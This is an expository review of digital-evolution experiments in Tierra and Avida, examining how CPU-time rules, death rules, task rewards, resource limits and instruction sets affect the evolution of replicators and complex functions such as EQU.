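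LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, asked why some random replicators evolve tasks more readily than others. They fixed the genome length at 15 and found 75 replicators in a billion random genomes. All but one belonged to two groups, named "hc" and "fg" after pairs of instructions in their code. The hc-replicators were better at evolving faster replication, and the fg-replicators at evolving tasks. Seven of the 12 fg-replicators evolved a task in all ten of their populations, but 36 of the 62 hc-replicators never evolved one.

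The difference comes from how hc-replicators and fg-replicators copy themselves. Both can use a copy loop, a short piece of code that repeats until the genome is complete. If the loop has L instructions, V of which copy, the fittest hc-replicators must execute 15 − L + 15L/V instructions to reproduce. An fg-replicator must execute another 15L, because it first runs through the loop about 15 times just to move its reading and writing positions into place. With a loop of five instructions, one of which copies, the hc-replicator executes 85 instructions and the fg-replicator 160.

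LaBar and his coauthors argue that hc-replicators fill their short genomes with improvements to copying, which leaves no room for tasks. To test this, they first let all the replicators evolve faster replication, then used the fittest descendants as new ancestors. The number of hc-replicators that evolved any task fell from 26 to 7, while the fg-replicators did about as well as before. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least where genomes can't grow.

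In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible genomes of eight instructions instead of a random sample. They found 914 replicators, again of the same two types. No genome of seven instructions could replicate. When they used each of the 914 to found ten populations whose genomes could grow, the trade-off disappeared. The fg-replicators gained more fitness and evolved more tasks, while hc-replicators rarely or never evolved any. C G and colleagues think the trade-off disappeared because genomes had room to grow, though the experiments also differed in starting length and mutation rates. If they are right, the relative strengths of the two types depend on whether the platform is set to let genomes grow.

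They also ran 200 competitions, each starting with ten copies of each of the 914 replicators in one world. In 131 of them, the most abundant genotype descended from one of the three replicators that were fittest at the start. So selection makes the ancestor fairly repeatable when replicators are common, but if they are so rare that only one appears, the ancestor is a matter of chance, and the effects can last for the whole run.

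Comparisons between platforms need several ancestors on each. A genome written for Tierra won't run on Avida, so an experimenter cannot hold the ancestor fixed while changing the platform. If each platform has only one ancestor, nobody can tell whether the platform or the ancestor caused a difference.

### What replays on one platform cannot reveal

More replicates, longer histories and more ancestors make an estimate more reliable, but only for the platform that produced it. A rule that is the same in every run can determine the outcome of every run, but it causes no differences among runs, so it adds nothing to the measured effect of chance or history.

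All 914 of the shortest replicators, for example, contain the same three instructions, which request memory, copy an instruction and divide. Avida's standard instruction set offers no other way to do these things, so the agreement is not evidence of a general law of self-replication. The frequency of replicators also depends on the instruction set. LaBar, Adami and Hintze recall that Avida's designers wrote ancestors by hand because they thought random search would never find a replicator. The standard instructions have changed since 1993, and a search using the current ones does find replicators.

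To measure the effect of the platform itself, an experiment needs several platforms, several ancestors on each platform and several replicates of each ancestor. Running a million populations on each of two platforms would give almost exact success rates for both, but still only a sample of two for judging how much platforms differ in general.

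## Checking how CPU time and death are allocated

To find out how a fixed rule affects a result, an experimenter has to change the rule. The division of CPU time is convenient to start with because Tierra and Avida both let the experimenter change it with a few settings. It is also easy to overlook, because giving every organism the same number of cycles doesn't look like a choice, even though it strongly favors short genomes.

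### How the slicer power picks the winner

In Tierra, an organism of length L receives CPU time in proportion to L^p, where p is the slicer power. If it needs C cycles to produce an offspring, it reproduces at a rate proportional to L^p / C.

Ray's *Complex Structures* (1995) gives figures to use in this formula. Ray started eight runs from an 82-instruction ancestor, using a later instruction set than in the first Tierra experiments, and set the slicer to favor small genomes. The ancestor needed 688 cycles per offspring. One run ended with a 24-instruction organism that needed 95 cycles, and another with a 43-instruction organism that needed 143.

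If every organism gets the same amount of CPU time (p = 0), reproduction rate depends only on C, and the 24-instruction organism reproduces 1.5 times as fast as the 43-instruction one. With p = 1, which Ray calls size-neutral, the rates are 24/95 = 0.253 and 43/143 = 0.301, so the longer organism reproduces 19 percent faster. The rates are equal when (43/24)^p = 143/95, at a p of about 0.7, so the slicer power alone determines which of these two programs is fitter.

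The longer organism does well at p = 1 because of a programming technique called loop unrolling. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, subtracts one from a counter, checks whether the counter has reached zero and jumps back to the start. The first two steps do the copying, and the check and jump are overhead. The 43-instruction organism does the first two steps three times before each check and jump, so it checks and jumps only a third as often. The repeated steps also make its program longer, so it has more to copy.

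The table compares the ancestor with five of the eight evolved organisms. The last three columns show the rates calculated by applying the formula to Ray's data, scaled so that the ancestor's rate is 1 at each setting.

| Length | Instructions copied per loop | Cycles per offspring | Rate at p = 0 | Rate at p = 1 | Rate at p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 688 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 43 | 3 | 143 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
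| 35 | 3 | 122 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 26 | 2 | 97 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 2 | 95 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 23 | 1 | 114 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

At p = 0, organisms get equal shares of CPU time, so those that reproduce in the fewest cycles have the advantage. The 24-instruction organism reproduces faster than the shortest organism, despite being one instruction longer, because it copies two instructions per loop. At p = 2, the ancestor would outcompete three of its five descendants, so selection would have opposed much of the evolution that Ray observed.

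Ray noticed that the longer organisms used fewer cycles per instruction copied, and suggested that these runs had not become stuck at a poor solution. But cycles per instruction determine the reproduction rate only at p = 1. When organisms get equal shares of CPU time, the 43-instruction organism reproduces the slowest of the eight, so by that standard its run did get stuck.

The formula ignores death and interactions between organisms, and some of Ray's other experiments show that these can matter. With mutation off and small genomes favored, Ray put a 79-instruction organism into a soup with one organism of another length. When the rival had 80 instructions, the two populations settled into a small cycle that repeated exactly. With 4 percent more to copy, a rival of 82 instructions should have died out, but neither population gained an advantage. A clear bias toward the shorter organism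 appeared only when the rival had 90 instructions. A rival of 93, with 18 percent more to copy, died out after about six million executed instructions.

A difference of a few percent in the calculated rate doesn't reliably decide a competition in Tierra. The 50 percent advantage of the 24-instruction organism at p = 0 probably would, but the 19 percent advantage of the 43-instruction organism at p = 1 is less certain to do so.

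### What evolved under each setting

When the slicer favored small genomes, Tierra's original 80-instruction ancestor evolved into organisms of 22 to 30 instructions in as few as 300 million executed instructions, and small parasites multiplied. The 22-instruction organism took 146 cycles to produce its first offspring, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

When the slicer favored large genomes, lengths usually rose in small steps and leveled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they kept growing past 23,000.

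Of his long runs, Ray studied the size-neutral ones most thoroughly, following them for up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Genomes stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, one or two genome lengths would dominate for a long time, followed by a chaotic period in which no length dominated.

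Ray compared the steady growth in the runs favoring large genomes to gradualism, and the long pauses and sudden jumps in the size-neutral runs to punctuated equilibrium. These are rival accounts of how species change in the fossil record, and someone who saw only one set of runs could cite Tierra as evidence for the account it resembled. The slicer power may not be the only cause of the difference, because Ray also let template searches extend much further than usual in the size-neutral runs.

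Ray doesn't explain the jump to long genomes. At p = 1, a longer organism has a small advantage, because the fixed steps of reproduction, such as measuring itself, take a smaller share of its CPU time. But copying takes about 800 of the ancestor's 839 cycles, so an organism with the same copy loop would gain less than 5 percent this way at any length. It would also suffer more copying errors per offspring. The long organisms must therefore have had some other advantage, such as a better copy loop or a way to get more CPU time.

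Checking which rule a Tierra run used requires reading both the slicer power and the setting that turns size-dependent slices on or off. The sample settings file in Ray's manual for Tierra turns them off, so Tierra ignores the file's slicer power of 1, which would otherwise make the allocation size-neutral. Every organism gets slices of random length that average 25 cycles, whatever its size, so these settings favor small genomes.

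The manual also describes a different rule, in which simulated photons hit random points in the soup. An organism hit by a photon gets more CPU time the more closely its code matches a fixed pattern. It could therefore benefit from carrying copies of the pattern that serve no other purpose.

### Getting CPU time for empty memory

The L in Tierra's formula is the size of the memory block an organism holds, which can be larger than its genome. At the end of a size-neutral run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found an organism that exploited this. Its genome had 36 instructions, but it occupied a block of 72. Before requesting memory for an offspring, it doubled the length it had calculated. Each offspring therefore started with a half-empty block and twice the CPU time it would have received for its genome alone.

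The organism also used the doubled length to set the counter that controls copying, so it had to subtract two from the counter for every instruction it copied. Its unrolled loop copied three instructions in 18 cycles, or six cycles each, compared with the ancestor's ten. Without the extra subtractions, it would have needed only five. But because it received twice the CPU time, its six cycles were equivalent to three.

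At p = 0, claiming extra memory would bring no extra CPU time, and the extra subtractions would only slow the organism down. Loop unrolling depends much less on the CPU rule. It evolved in this size-neutral run and in several of the runs that favored small genomes, under two different instruction sets.

*Soup settings*, from the documentation for MacTierra, a Macintosh version of Tierra, explains that size-neutral selection can produce large organisms that get plenty of CPU time but use only a small part of their space. To discourage this, the option "Select for lean creatures" gives more CPU time to organisms that use a larger share of their genome when they reproduce. The option replaces one selection pressure with another, so it doesn't make a run neutral.

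In Tierra, an organism can divide only after copying enough instructions into its offspring's block. Ray added this rule to stop some mutants from producing large numbers of empty offspring. In the sample settings, the number of copied instructions must be at least 70 percent of the parent's size. The organism in the 72-instruction block copies only 36 instructions, so it could not divide under those settings. Whether the doubling trick works therefore depends on this threshold as well as on the slicer power.

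### Merit in Avida

In Avida, merit takes the place of L^p, so an organism reproduces at a rate proportional to its merit divided by the cycles it needs per offspring. Newer papers may call merit "metabolic rate", the term that Devosoft, the group that develops Avida, now prefers in its *General writing tips*.

Adami explains that organisms receive a base amount of CPU time in proportion to their genome length, plus bonuses for performing tasks. Copying time also grows with length, so length alone makes little difference. The base amount corresponds to p = 1 in Tierra.

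Avida's length-based merit has a large effect on whether complexity evolves, because it makes it much easier for genomes to accumulate code for tasks. Suppose a 20-instruction organism acquires another 20 instructions that let it perform a task. It now needs about twice as much CPU time to copy itself. If all organisms had the same base merit, the task bonus would have to double the organism's CPU time just for it to copy itself as often as before. When base merit is proportional to length, the longer genome already receives twice the CPU time, so even a small bonus lets it copy itself more often, as long as the bonus covers the cycles spent running the new code.

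In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier used both rules in Avida, with 100 populations for each set of conditions. They took organisms that had evolved in a world with many rewarded tasks, moved them to a world with no rewards and gave every organism equal CPU time. Genomes shrank as the organisms lost code that had become useless, and replication became faster. Ofria and his coauthors compare this to a 1967 experiment in which RNA molecules replicating in a test tube shrank to about a seventh of their original length.

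In further experiments, CPU time was proportional to genome length and the ancestor had 20 instructions. The environments rewarded 0, 10 or 78 tasks, and genomes grew longer in environments that rewarded more tasks.

These results fit the calculation, but they don't isolate the effect of the CPU rule, because the experiments with equal shares also began with different organisms. A cleaner test would move the same task-performing organisms into the world without task rewards under both rules. With length-based shares, they should still lose their tasks but have much less reason to shrink. Some pressure to shrink would remain, since a shorter genome has fewer sites that can mutate.

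Avida also offers two schedulers that allocate CPU time according to merit. The default scheduler keeps each organism's share as close as possible to its merit throughout the run. The alternative picks the next organism at random, with chances proportional to merit. Both give the same shares on average, but Ofria and Wilke warn that organisms can become synchronized under the default scheduler, especially when mutation rates are low and one genotype is common. MacTierra varies the length of its slices at random to avoid the same problem. If an oscillation disappears under random scheduling, synchronization probably caused it. This check would suit the exactly repeating cycle between Ray's organisms of 79 and 80 instructions.

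Comparisons between CPU rules also depend on how the experimenter measures time. With equal shares of CPU time, Ray's 24-instruction organism can produce seven offspring in the time the 82-instruction ancestor takes to produce one. If two Avida experiments run for the same number of updates, the one with faster replicators goes through more generations. It may evolve further for that reason alone, so a fair comparison should report generations as well as updates.

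### Choosing which organisms die

On both platforms, organisms usually die to make room for others, so the rule for choosing which ones die also creates selection pressure. Tierra's reaper moves an organism one place closer to death for each instruction that fails, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors. An organism can move one place away from death by successfully executing either of two instructions that are hard to execute without an error. Tierra therefore favors correct execution directly, in addition to any benefit correct execution has for reproduction.

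Organisms can still evolve to make errors if the benefit is large enough. The 22-instruction organism has its "divide" instruction near the beginning of its program. The first time it reaches this instruction, it has no offspring to release, so the instruction fails. After copying itself, it jumps back to the beginning, where "divide" now works. A reaper that killed organisms at their first error would have ruled out this design.

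Another setting controls how random death is. At 0, the reaper always kills the organism at the head of the queue, and at 1 it kills at random, so an organism's age and errors don't affect whether it is chosen. The manual's sample value of 0.3 makes the reaper choose at random from the first 30 percent of the queue.

Running Tierra at both extremes would show how much a result depends on the error rule. The cycles of hosts and parasites are an obvious test case, because parasites that can't find a host make errors, which move them closer to death. If killing were random, these parasites still couldn't reproduce, but they would take up memory for longer, which might slow the hosts' recovery.

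Organisms can also cause deaths by requesting memory, because the reaper kills organisms to make room. Without a limit, a mutant could request the whole soup and trigger a mass killing. The sample settings therefore reject any request for more than three times the organism's own size.

In Avida, where newborns replace other organisms, an experimenter can also limit lifespan, measured in executed instructions. The limit can be the same for all organisms or proportional to genome length, and this choice has much the same effect as the choice of slicer power. Organisms with the lengths and cycle counts of Ray's 24-, 43- and 82-instruction programs would produce five, three and no offspring, respectively, if each could execute 500 instructions, and five, six and two if each could execute 20 times its genome length. A fixed limit therefore favors the shortest organism, while a proportional limit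 favors the one that uses the fewest cycles per instruction in its genome.

Without such a limit, an Avida population can become sterile and still appear to be alive. With no newborns to replace them, the existing programs keep running and the world stays full. Ofria and Wilke warn that this can produce confusing results if the researcher doesn't identify the cause. Researchers can detect the problem from the number of births, but not from population size. Tierra has a setting that stops a run when no organism has divided within a given number of instructions, which is five million in the sample file.

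## Changing the rewards and the supply of resources

In Avida, task rewards can affect an organism's merit far more than its genome length does. Under the standard rewards, an organism that performs all nine logic tasks has about 34 million times the merit of an equally long one that performs none. Experimenters can change the reward for each task, how the rewards combine and whether they run out, so they can test how much a result depends on the rewards.

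### How Avida pays for tasks

Avida's standard reward for a task depends on the minimum number of NAND operations the task needs. NOT and NAND need one, and each doubles an organism's merit. Every further operation doubles the reward, up to EQU, which needs five and multiplies merit by 32. Avida rewards each task only once in an organism's life.

*The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources* (Walker, 2012) explains that Avida can also add the rewards together. This changes which mutations are beneficial. Suppose a mutation lets an organism perform EQU, worth 32, but stops it from performing NOR and XOR, worth 16 each. If rewards multiply, the organism's merit is divided by 256 and multiplied by 32, so it falls to an eighth. If they add, the organism loses 32 and gains 32, so its merit stays the same.

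Rewarding the same task repeatedly works better when rewards are added to merit than when they multiply it. If Avida multiplied merit every time, performing NOT five times would raise merit as much as performing EQU once. The limited-resource environment that comes with Avida adds its rewards and gives them up to 25 times for each task.

Other environments differ more from the standard one. Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, used one that rewards 77 logic functions, each of which doubles merit regardless of difficulty. Another rewards the first 32 Fibonacci numbers an organism outputs, then penalizes further output, so 64 extra numbers cancel the whole gain.

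### The EQU experiment

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* used the standard rewards in unlimited supply, so one organism's rewards did not reduce what the others could earn. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor and evolved for 100,000 updates. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that could earn all nine rewards, but in none of the 50 that could earn only the reward for EQU. The EQU-only populations had shorter genomes and faster generations, and they failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million.

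To see how EQU had evolved in one population, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that could perform it and disabled each instruction, one at a time. EQU needed 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and simpler tasks also needed 22 of those 35. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been a necessary step toward EQU in that genome.

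They also tested whether EQU depended on any particular simpler task. In 36 environments they withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler tasks, covering every combination, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when all eight simpler tasks were rewarded, a drop that chance could explain. So no single task or pair of tasks is indispensable. But every one of these environments still rewarded at least six simpler tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.

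Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding tasks from which EQU could be built. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediate steps. This is a good answer to the question of whether selection can build a complex function from simpler ones, but not to the question of how often an environment offers such steps.

The size of the rewards also mattered. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU removed the ability to perform at least one simpler task, and 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

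### Drawing on a limited supply

In the environments described so far, a task earns the same reward however many organisms perform it. Avida can instead give each task a pool of resource that organisms use up. Bryson and Ofria's Limited-9 environment does this for the nine standard tasks. In every update, 100 units flow into each pool and 1 percent of its contents flows out. An unused pool therefore levels off at 10,000 units, where outflow equals inflow.

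An organism that performs a task takes at most 0.25 percent of the pool. Walker, who used the same rates, also capped the amount at one unit. An organism that takes a full unit gets the standard reward. If it takes a smaller amount A, a task that needs n NAND operations multiplies its merit by 2^(nA).

Walker estimates that a pool in regular use holds between 30 and 100 units. At 100 units, an organism gets a quarter of a unit, so NAND multiplies its merit by only 1.19. But the first organism to perform EQU draws on a full pool and gets the whole 32-fold reward, so rare abilities bring larger rewards than common ones.

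For the same reason, average fitness can fall while organisms perform more tasks. When EQU first evolves, its pool holds enough for thousands of organisms to get the full reward. Once they have run the pool down, they share the inflow. *Natural Niching* (Goings, 2010) reports that organisms in the standard environment took 6.3 updates to reproduce on average. At that rate, 630 units flow in per lifetime. If all 3,600 organisms perform EQU, each gets 0.175 units, and EQU multiplies its merit by only 1.8. An organism that stopped performing the task would still lose almost half its merit, so selection preserves EQU even though each organism gets a far smaller reward than the first performers did.

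The same calculation for all nine tasks gives a combined reward of about 21-fold, compared with 34 million-fold when the supply is unlimited. Fitness values from the two environments are therefore not comparable. Bryson and Ofria also report task success, the share of the rewarded tasks that the average organism performs. In Limited-9, one of their changes to the instruction set raised task success slightly while fitness fell.

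### Why a limited supply favors EQU

Walker and Goings compared the standard rewards in limited and unlimited supply. They also tried two steeper sets of rewards in unlimited supply. One raised the reward for EQU to 2^21, twice the 2^20 that the other eight tasks earn together, so an organism that gained EQU came out ahead even if it lost all the others. The other made each level of difficulty worth more than all the easier tasks combined, with a reward of 2^81 for EQU. The table shows how many populations could perform EQU after 100,000 updates.

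| Rewards | Walker, of 200 | Goings, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, unlimited | 67 | 21 |
| EQU raised to 2^21, unlimited | 100 | 48 |
| Every level raised, unlimited | 136 | 56 |
| Standard, limited (100 units per update) | 167 | 79 |

An organism loses less by trading simple tasks for harder ones when rewards are steeper, and the table suggests that easier trades explain much of the advantage of a limited supply. When a task's pool is nearly empty, an organism loses little by giving that task up. Of the 167 mutations that introduced EQU in Walker's limited environment, 50 would have been neutral or harmful with an unlimited supply. Goings reports a much higher share, 65 of 79, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

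Trades that lose little don't explain everything, since the limited supply still did better than either steeper set of rewards. Walker measured how often mutations produced EQU by removing its reward and replacing every mutation that would have introduced it. Such mutations occurred 28.6 times per 1,000 updates with an inflow of 100 units, and 3.6 times with an unlimited supply. Both researchers suspected that more diverse populations have more ways to evolve EQU.

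But diversity alone wasn't enough to produce EQU often either. Populations were most diverse at an inflow of about 10 units, where mutations produced EQU only 2.9 times per 1,000 updates. The typical organism there performed two tasks, compared with six at an inflow of 100. The organisms in a population can perform all the simpler tasks between them without any one organism combining enough of those tasks to build EQU.

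The results also depend on how researchers count successes. Goings noticed that some populations evolved EQU and then lost it. By the end of the runs, EQU had appeared at least once in nearly as many populations with an unlimited supply as with a limited one. The difference in the table therefore mostly reflects whether populations kept EQU, although EQU also appeared earlier and more often when the supply was limited.

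### From one type to several

For its first seven years, Avida ran with only a single niche, so all organisms made their living in the same way. Adami defends this as caution, arguing that it made little sense to study many niches before understanding one. Goings credits Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria with the first study of limited resources in Avida, in 2002. They found that several types of organism could coexist stably when resources were limited, whereas an unlimited supply led to a single type.

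In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues varied the resource supply rate over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate. Each world held 3,000 organisms and nine resources that flowed in at equal rates. Newborns replaced random organisms anywhere in the world, so living far apart did not protect one type from another.

The number of species was highest at intermediate resource inflows, though no run ended with more than six. When resources were very scarce, organisms lost more by performing tasks than they gained. When resources were abundant, organisms couldn't deplete them, so rare types had no advantage and the fastest replicator took over. At intermediate inflows, a species that became rare left more of its resource unused and could recover. Chow and colleagues confirmed this by reintroducing species at low numbers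 into an established community and finding that they grew back.

Whether an inflow is intermediate depends on the size of the world. Each organism's share is roughly the inflow per lifetime divided by the number of organisms using the resource, so a world ten times as large needs ten times the inflow for the resource to be equally scarce. Goings calculated that a resource would stop limiting a population of 3,600 organisms at an inflow of about 545 units per update. As expected, EQU evolved about as rarely at an inflow of 1,000 (24 of 100 populations) as with an unlimited supply (21 of 100).

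Coexistence also depends on how much an organism can take at a time. In simpler tests with 1,000 organisms, Goings found that a group living on its own resource stayed stable in size when each organism could take from 0.25 to 100 percent of the pool. At 0.025 percent, the group varied widely in size and often died out, because the advantage of being rare was too weak to overcome chance.

Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, repeated the experiment 100 times at an inflow of 10 units and found an average of 3.55 species. In further runs, they reduced the population to a single organism halfway through. The average number of species recovered, but how the species divided the resources kept changing, whether or not the population had been reduced. The number of species is therefore much more predictable than what each species does.

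The counting method groups organisms by how closely they are related, which requires a cutoff. Olson and colleagues chose the cutoff so that at most a quarter of runs with unlimited resources would appear to contain two species, so the count can't serve as independent evidence that unlimited resources produce only one. Switching off mutation and waiting to see which genotypes persist gives better evidence, and Olson and colleagues report that the two methods agree well.

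### Claims that hold under different rewards

The claim that EQU builds on simpler tasks has held up under very different rewards. EQU evolved with standard and steeper rewards, and with limited and unlimited supplies of resources, but in each case simpler tasks were also rewarded. EQU can evolve even when harder tasks don't earn larger rewards, as it did in Zaman and colleagues' parasite experiment. But it evolved there only in populations with parasites, so rewarding simpler tasks isn't always enough.

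How often EQU evolves depends on the setup. Even with the standard rewards in unlimited supply, the proportion of populations with EQU was 46 percent in the original experiment, 34 percent in Walker's and 21 percent in Goings's. The difference between 46 and 21 percent is too large to be due to chance. The studies used different versions of Avida, and Goings counted only populations that still performed EQU at the end.

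With an unlimited supply of resources, one type becomes dominant under several reward schemes, but which type depends on the scheme. With the standard rewards, it is usually a generalist that performs all nine tasks. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, the dominant type at the highest inflow was a specialist that didn't perform the harder tasks. Walker attributes this to the experiment's equal rewards for all tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bryson and Ofria also rewarded their 77 functions equally, and with their best instruction set the typical population performed about half of them. A more likely reason is that Chow and colleagues' organisms could use the same resource many times in one life, so they could gain more by repeating an easy task than by evolving a hard one.

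The length of the reward list limits how complex organisms become. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) notes that in single-niche Avida, complexity, measured as the information organisms have gained from their environment, rises for a time and then levels off. An organism that already performs all nine tasks has no further reward to evolve toward, so this leveling off is weak evidence that evolution itself tends to stall.

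## Changing the instruction set

The instruction set determines how many mutations it takes to reach a rewarded computation. EQU is hard to evolve in Avida largely because NAND is the only logic instruction. Changing the instruction set also changes the effect of nearly every mutation. Ray (1994), in *Evolution, Complexity, Entropy, and Artificial Reality*, found that evolution in Tierra was sensitive to the instruction set, while Bryson and Ofria found that evolution in Avida was surprisingly robust to changes in it.

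### Four languages for Tierra

In the summer of 1992, a small group met at the Santa Fe Institute to try to improve Tierra's original instruction set. According to *Four Artificial Worlds* (Ray, 1995), the group produced three rival proposals and no consensus, so Ray implemented all three and compared them.

The new sets let programs read input, write output and move numbers between registers and memory, none of which the original set allowed. They differ from each other mainly in how a program moves a number from one register to another. In set 2, a program first selects registers, and later instructions act on those registers. In set 3, it rotates and swaps the contents of the registers, as on a Hewlett-Packard calculator. In set 4, it pushes the number onto a stack and pops it into another register.

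Ray adapted the ancestor to each instruction set, then did eight runs with each new set and four with the original. *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* (Ray, 1995) lists the shortest program that evolved in each of the 28 runs.

| Set | Length of ancestor | Shortest program, range across runs | Average, as a share of the ancestor | Pattern of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 73 | 22–27 | 35% | Gradual, with an occasional jump |
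| 2 | 94 | 54–60 | 60% | Gradual |
| 3 | 93 | 34–54 | 48% | Gradual |
| 4 | 82 | 23–43 | 34% | Long periods without change, broken by jumps |

Chance can't explain all of these differences. Every run with set 4 shrank its ancestor to 52 percent of its original size or less, while no run with set 2 got below 57 percent. If the two sets were equivalent, the results from eight runs of each would fail to overlap about once in 6,400 tries.

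Whether change was gradual or came in jumps also varied with the language, as it had seemed to vary with Tierra's CPU rule.

Ray emphasized that the four instruction sets differ only subtly, and that it was impossible to tell from the data which difference was responsible. Sets 1 and 4, which shrank the most and were the only ones to show jumps, both rely heavily on the stack to move numbers between registers. But programs in set 2 can use the stack too, so stack use is only a possible explanation. Each set also had only one ancestor. The shortest possible replicator may also be longer in some sets than in others. All eight runs with set 2 stopped between 54 and 60 instructions, which is consistent with their having nearly reached such a limit.

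In *Evolvability and the Language*, Ray (1996) looked back on the experiment and pointed out that no theory predicted which languages would evolve well. Engineers choose a genetic language every time they evolve a design, and they had nothing to guide the choice.

### Why Core War code did not adapt

Ofria and colleagues worked within a single platform, Avida, where they could change the language and keep the other rules. One of their experiments used a version of Redcode, the language of Core War. Ray had both protected the memory and replaced the language when he went from Coreworld's design to Tierra's, and this experiment helps separate the effects of those two changes.

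With Avida's protected memory, the Redcode programs survived but hardly evolved. More than 99.7 percent of the mutations in executed code were harmful, and nearly all the rest were neutral. In 100 runs, no mutation was beneficial after the first 70 generations, and the populations continued for at least 2,000 generations without adapting significantly.

Ray had blamed Redcode's arguments, which are numbers included in its instructions. Tierra's and Avida's instructions have no arguments. If a mutation changes a Redcode instruction but not its arguments, or the arguments but not the instruction, the two seldom make sense together.

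The figure of 99.7 percent is less unusual than it sounds. The hand-written ancestor that Ofria and colleagues used with Avida's standard instructions had a mutational robustness of 0.005, which means that about 99.5 percent of its single mutations were harmful. Its descendants still became more robust and evolved the ability to perform tasks, so a brittle ancestor doesn't prove that programs in a language can't evolve further. Redcode differed because its populations never evolved beyond their brittle starting point.

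Ordinary software is also much less brittle under other kinds of mutation. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, programs still passed all their tests after 36.8 percent of these mutations, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2 percent. Results were similar for source code and assembly code.

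Two differences probably account for much of the gap. Schulte and colleagues moved existing code around instead of inventing new code, which makes nonsensical combinations of instruction and argument less likely. Their standard was also more lenient, because a program that runs more slowly can still pass its tests, while a digital organism that copies itself more slowly loses to its competitors.

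Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, evolved Redcode programs by having a large language model make the edits. The programs they evolved against single opponents together defeated or tied with 283 of 294 human-written ones, although each beat only about 28 percent on its own. These programs weren't digital organisms, because they didn't have to reproduce and an outside algorithm selected them for winning battles. But they show that Redcode programs can improve when the edits are less random, so the 99.7 percent describes Redcode under random mutation, not the language alone.

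### How genome length gets locked

For their main comparison, Ofria and colleagues did 100 runs with each of five instruction sets, in a world that rewarded logic functions of up to three numbers. The standard set had 28 instructions. One alternative changed only the rule for matching templates, so that a search stopped at a copy of the template (direct matching) instead of its complement (complementary matching).

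This small change greatly affected how soon populations lost the ability to change their genome length. The ancestor measures itself by searching for the template at its end. If a mutation inserts an instruction, the measured length rises by one, and the organism requests the right amount of memory for its offspring. Genomes can therefore grow and shrink easily at this stage.

A mutation can make the search stop at the copy loop instead of the end. This would normally give the wrong length, but the organism can sometimes get the correct one by doing arithmetic on the wrong number, typically by doubling it. For example, a hypothetical organism with 40 instructions and a copy loop at position 20 could double 20 to get its length. The shortcut can also take far fewer instructions than the original method, so the organism reproduces faster and its descendants take over the population.

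An organism that calculates its length by doubling the position of its copy loop gets the wrong answer after an insertion. If the insertion falls after the loop, a 40-instruction genome grows to 41, but the loop stays at position 20, so the organism still calculates 40 and doesn't copy its last instruction. If the insertion falls before the loop, the loop moves to position 21 and the organism calculates 42, one too many. Ofria and colleagues found that such a lineage could change its length only if several instructions changed together in the right way. Its genome has little room for new tasks, because new code has to replace old code.

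Within the first 2,000 updates, before they had much chance to evolve tasks, 44.5 percent of runs with complementary matching locked their length in this way, compared with only 3 percent of runs with direct matching. The ancestor needs two pairs of templates, one for measuring itself and one for its copy loop. Complementary matching requires four different patterns for these pairs, and searches are more likely to find the wrong template.

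The two kinds of matching differed mostly in how soon genome length became fixed. After 20,000 updates, it was fixed in 72.5 percent of the runs with complementary matching and 58 percent of those with direct matching. By the end, it could still change freely in only 18 percent of the complementary runs and 29 percent of the direct runs.

Early locking also seems to explain why populations with direct matching became fitter. When Ofria and colleagues left out the runs that locked early, average fitness was 74.76 with complementary matching and 63.13 with direct matching, a difference that could be due to chance. This is reasonable evidence, though runs that avoided early locking may have had other chance advantages too.

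The other three sets support the same explanation. One added an instruction that returns the genome's length. In 96 of 100 runs organisms used it, and their genomes changed length easily. Another lacked no-operation instructions, and therefore templates, so the ancestor's length had to be written into its code as a number. Genome lengths rarely changed, and the populations adapted poorly. The last had 84 instructions, mostly variants of the standard ones, and its populations gained fitness more slowly. Ofria and colleagues suggest that the larger number of possible instructions made any particular useful substitution rarer.

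The researchers concluded that mutational robustness and the ability to evolve tend to go together, and that this is probably universal. Five instruction sets on one platform are weak evidence for a universal pattern. Robustness also rose with genome length, so part of it may come from carrying code that does nothing. Populations with the length-reporting instruction were less robust because they could discard such code.

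Locked length depends on the instruction set. In Avida's current default set, organisms don't need to calculate their length, because one instruction allocates the maximum space allowed and another splits off whatever the organism has copied. This trap is therefore missing from newer Avida experiments, including those that led Bryson and Ofria to call evolution robust.

### Twenty-five variants in seven environments

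Bryson and Ofria started from the current default set of 26 instructions and tested 25 modified sets in seven environments. They ran 200 populations for each combination, 35,000 in total, for 100,000 updates each.

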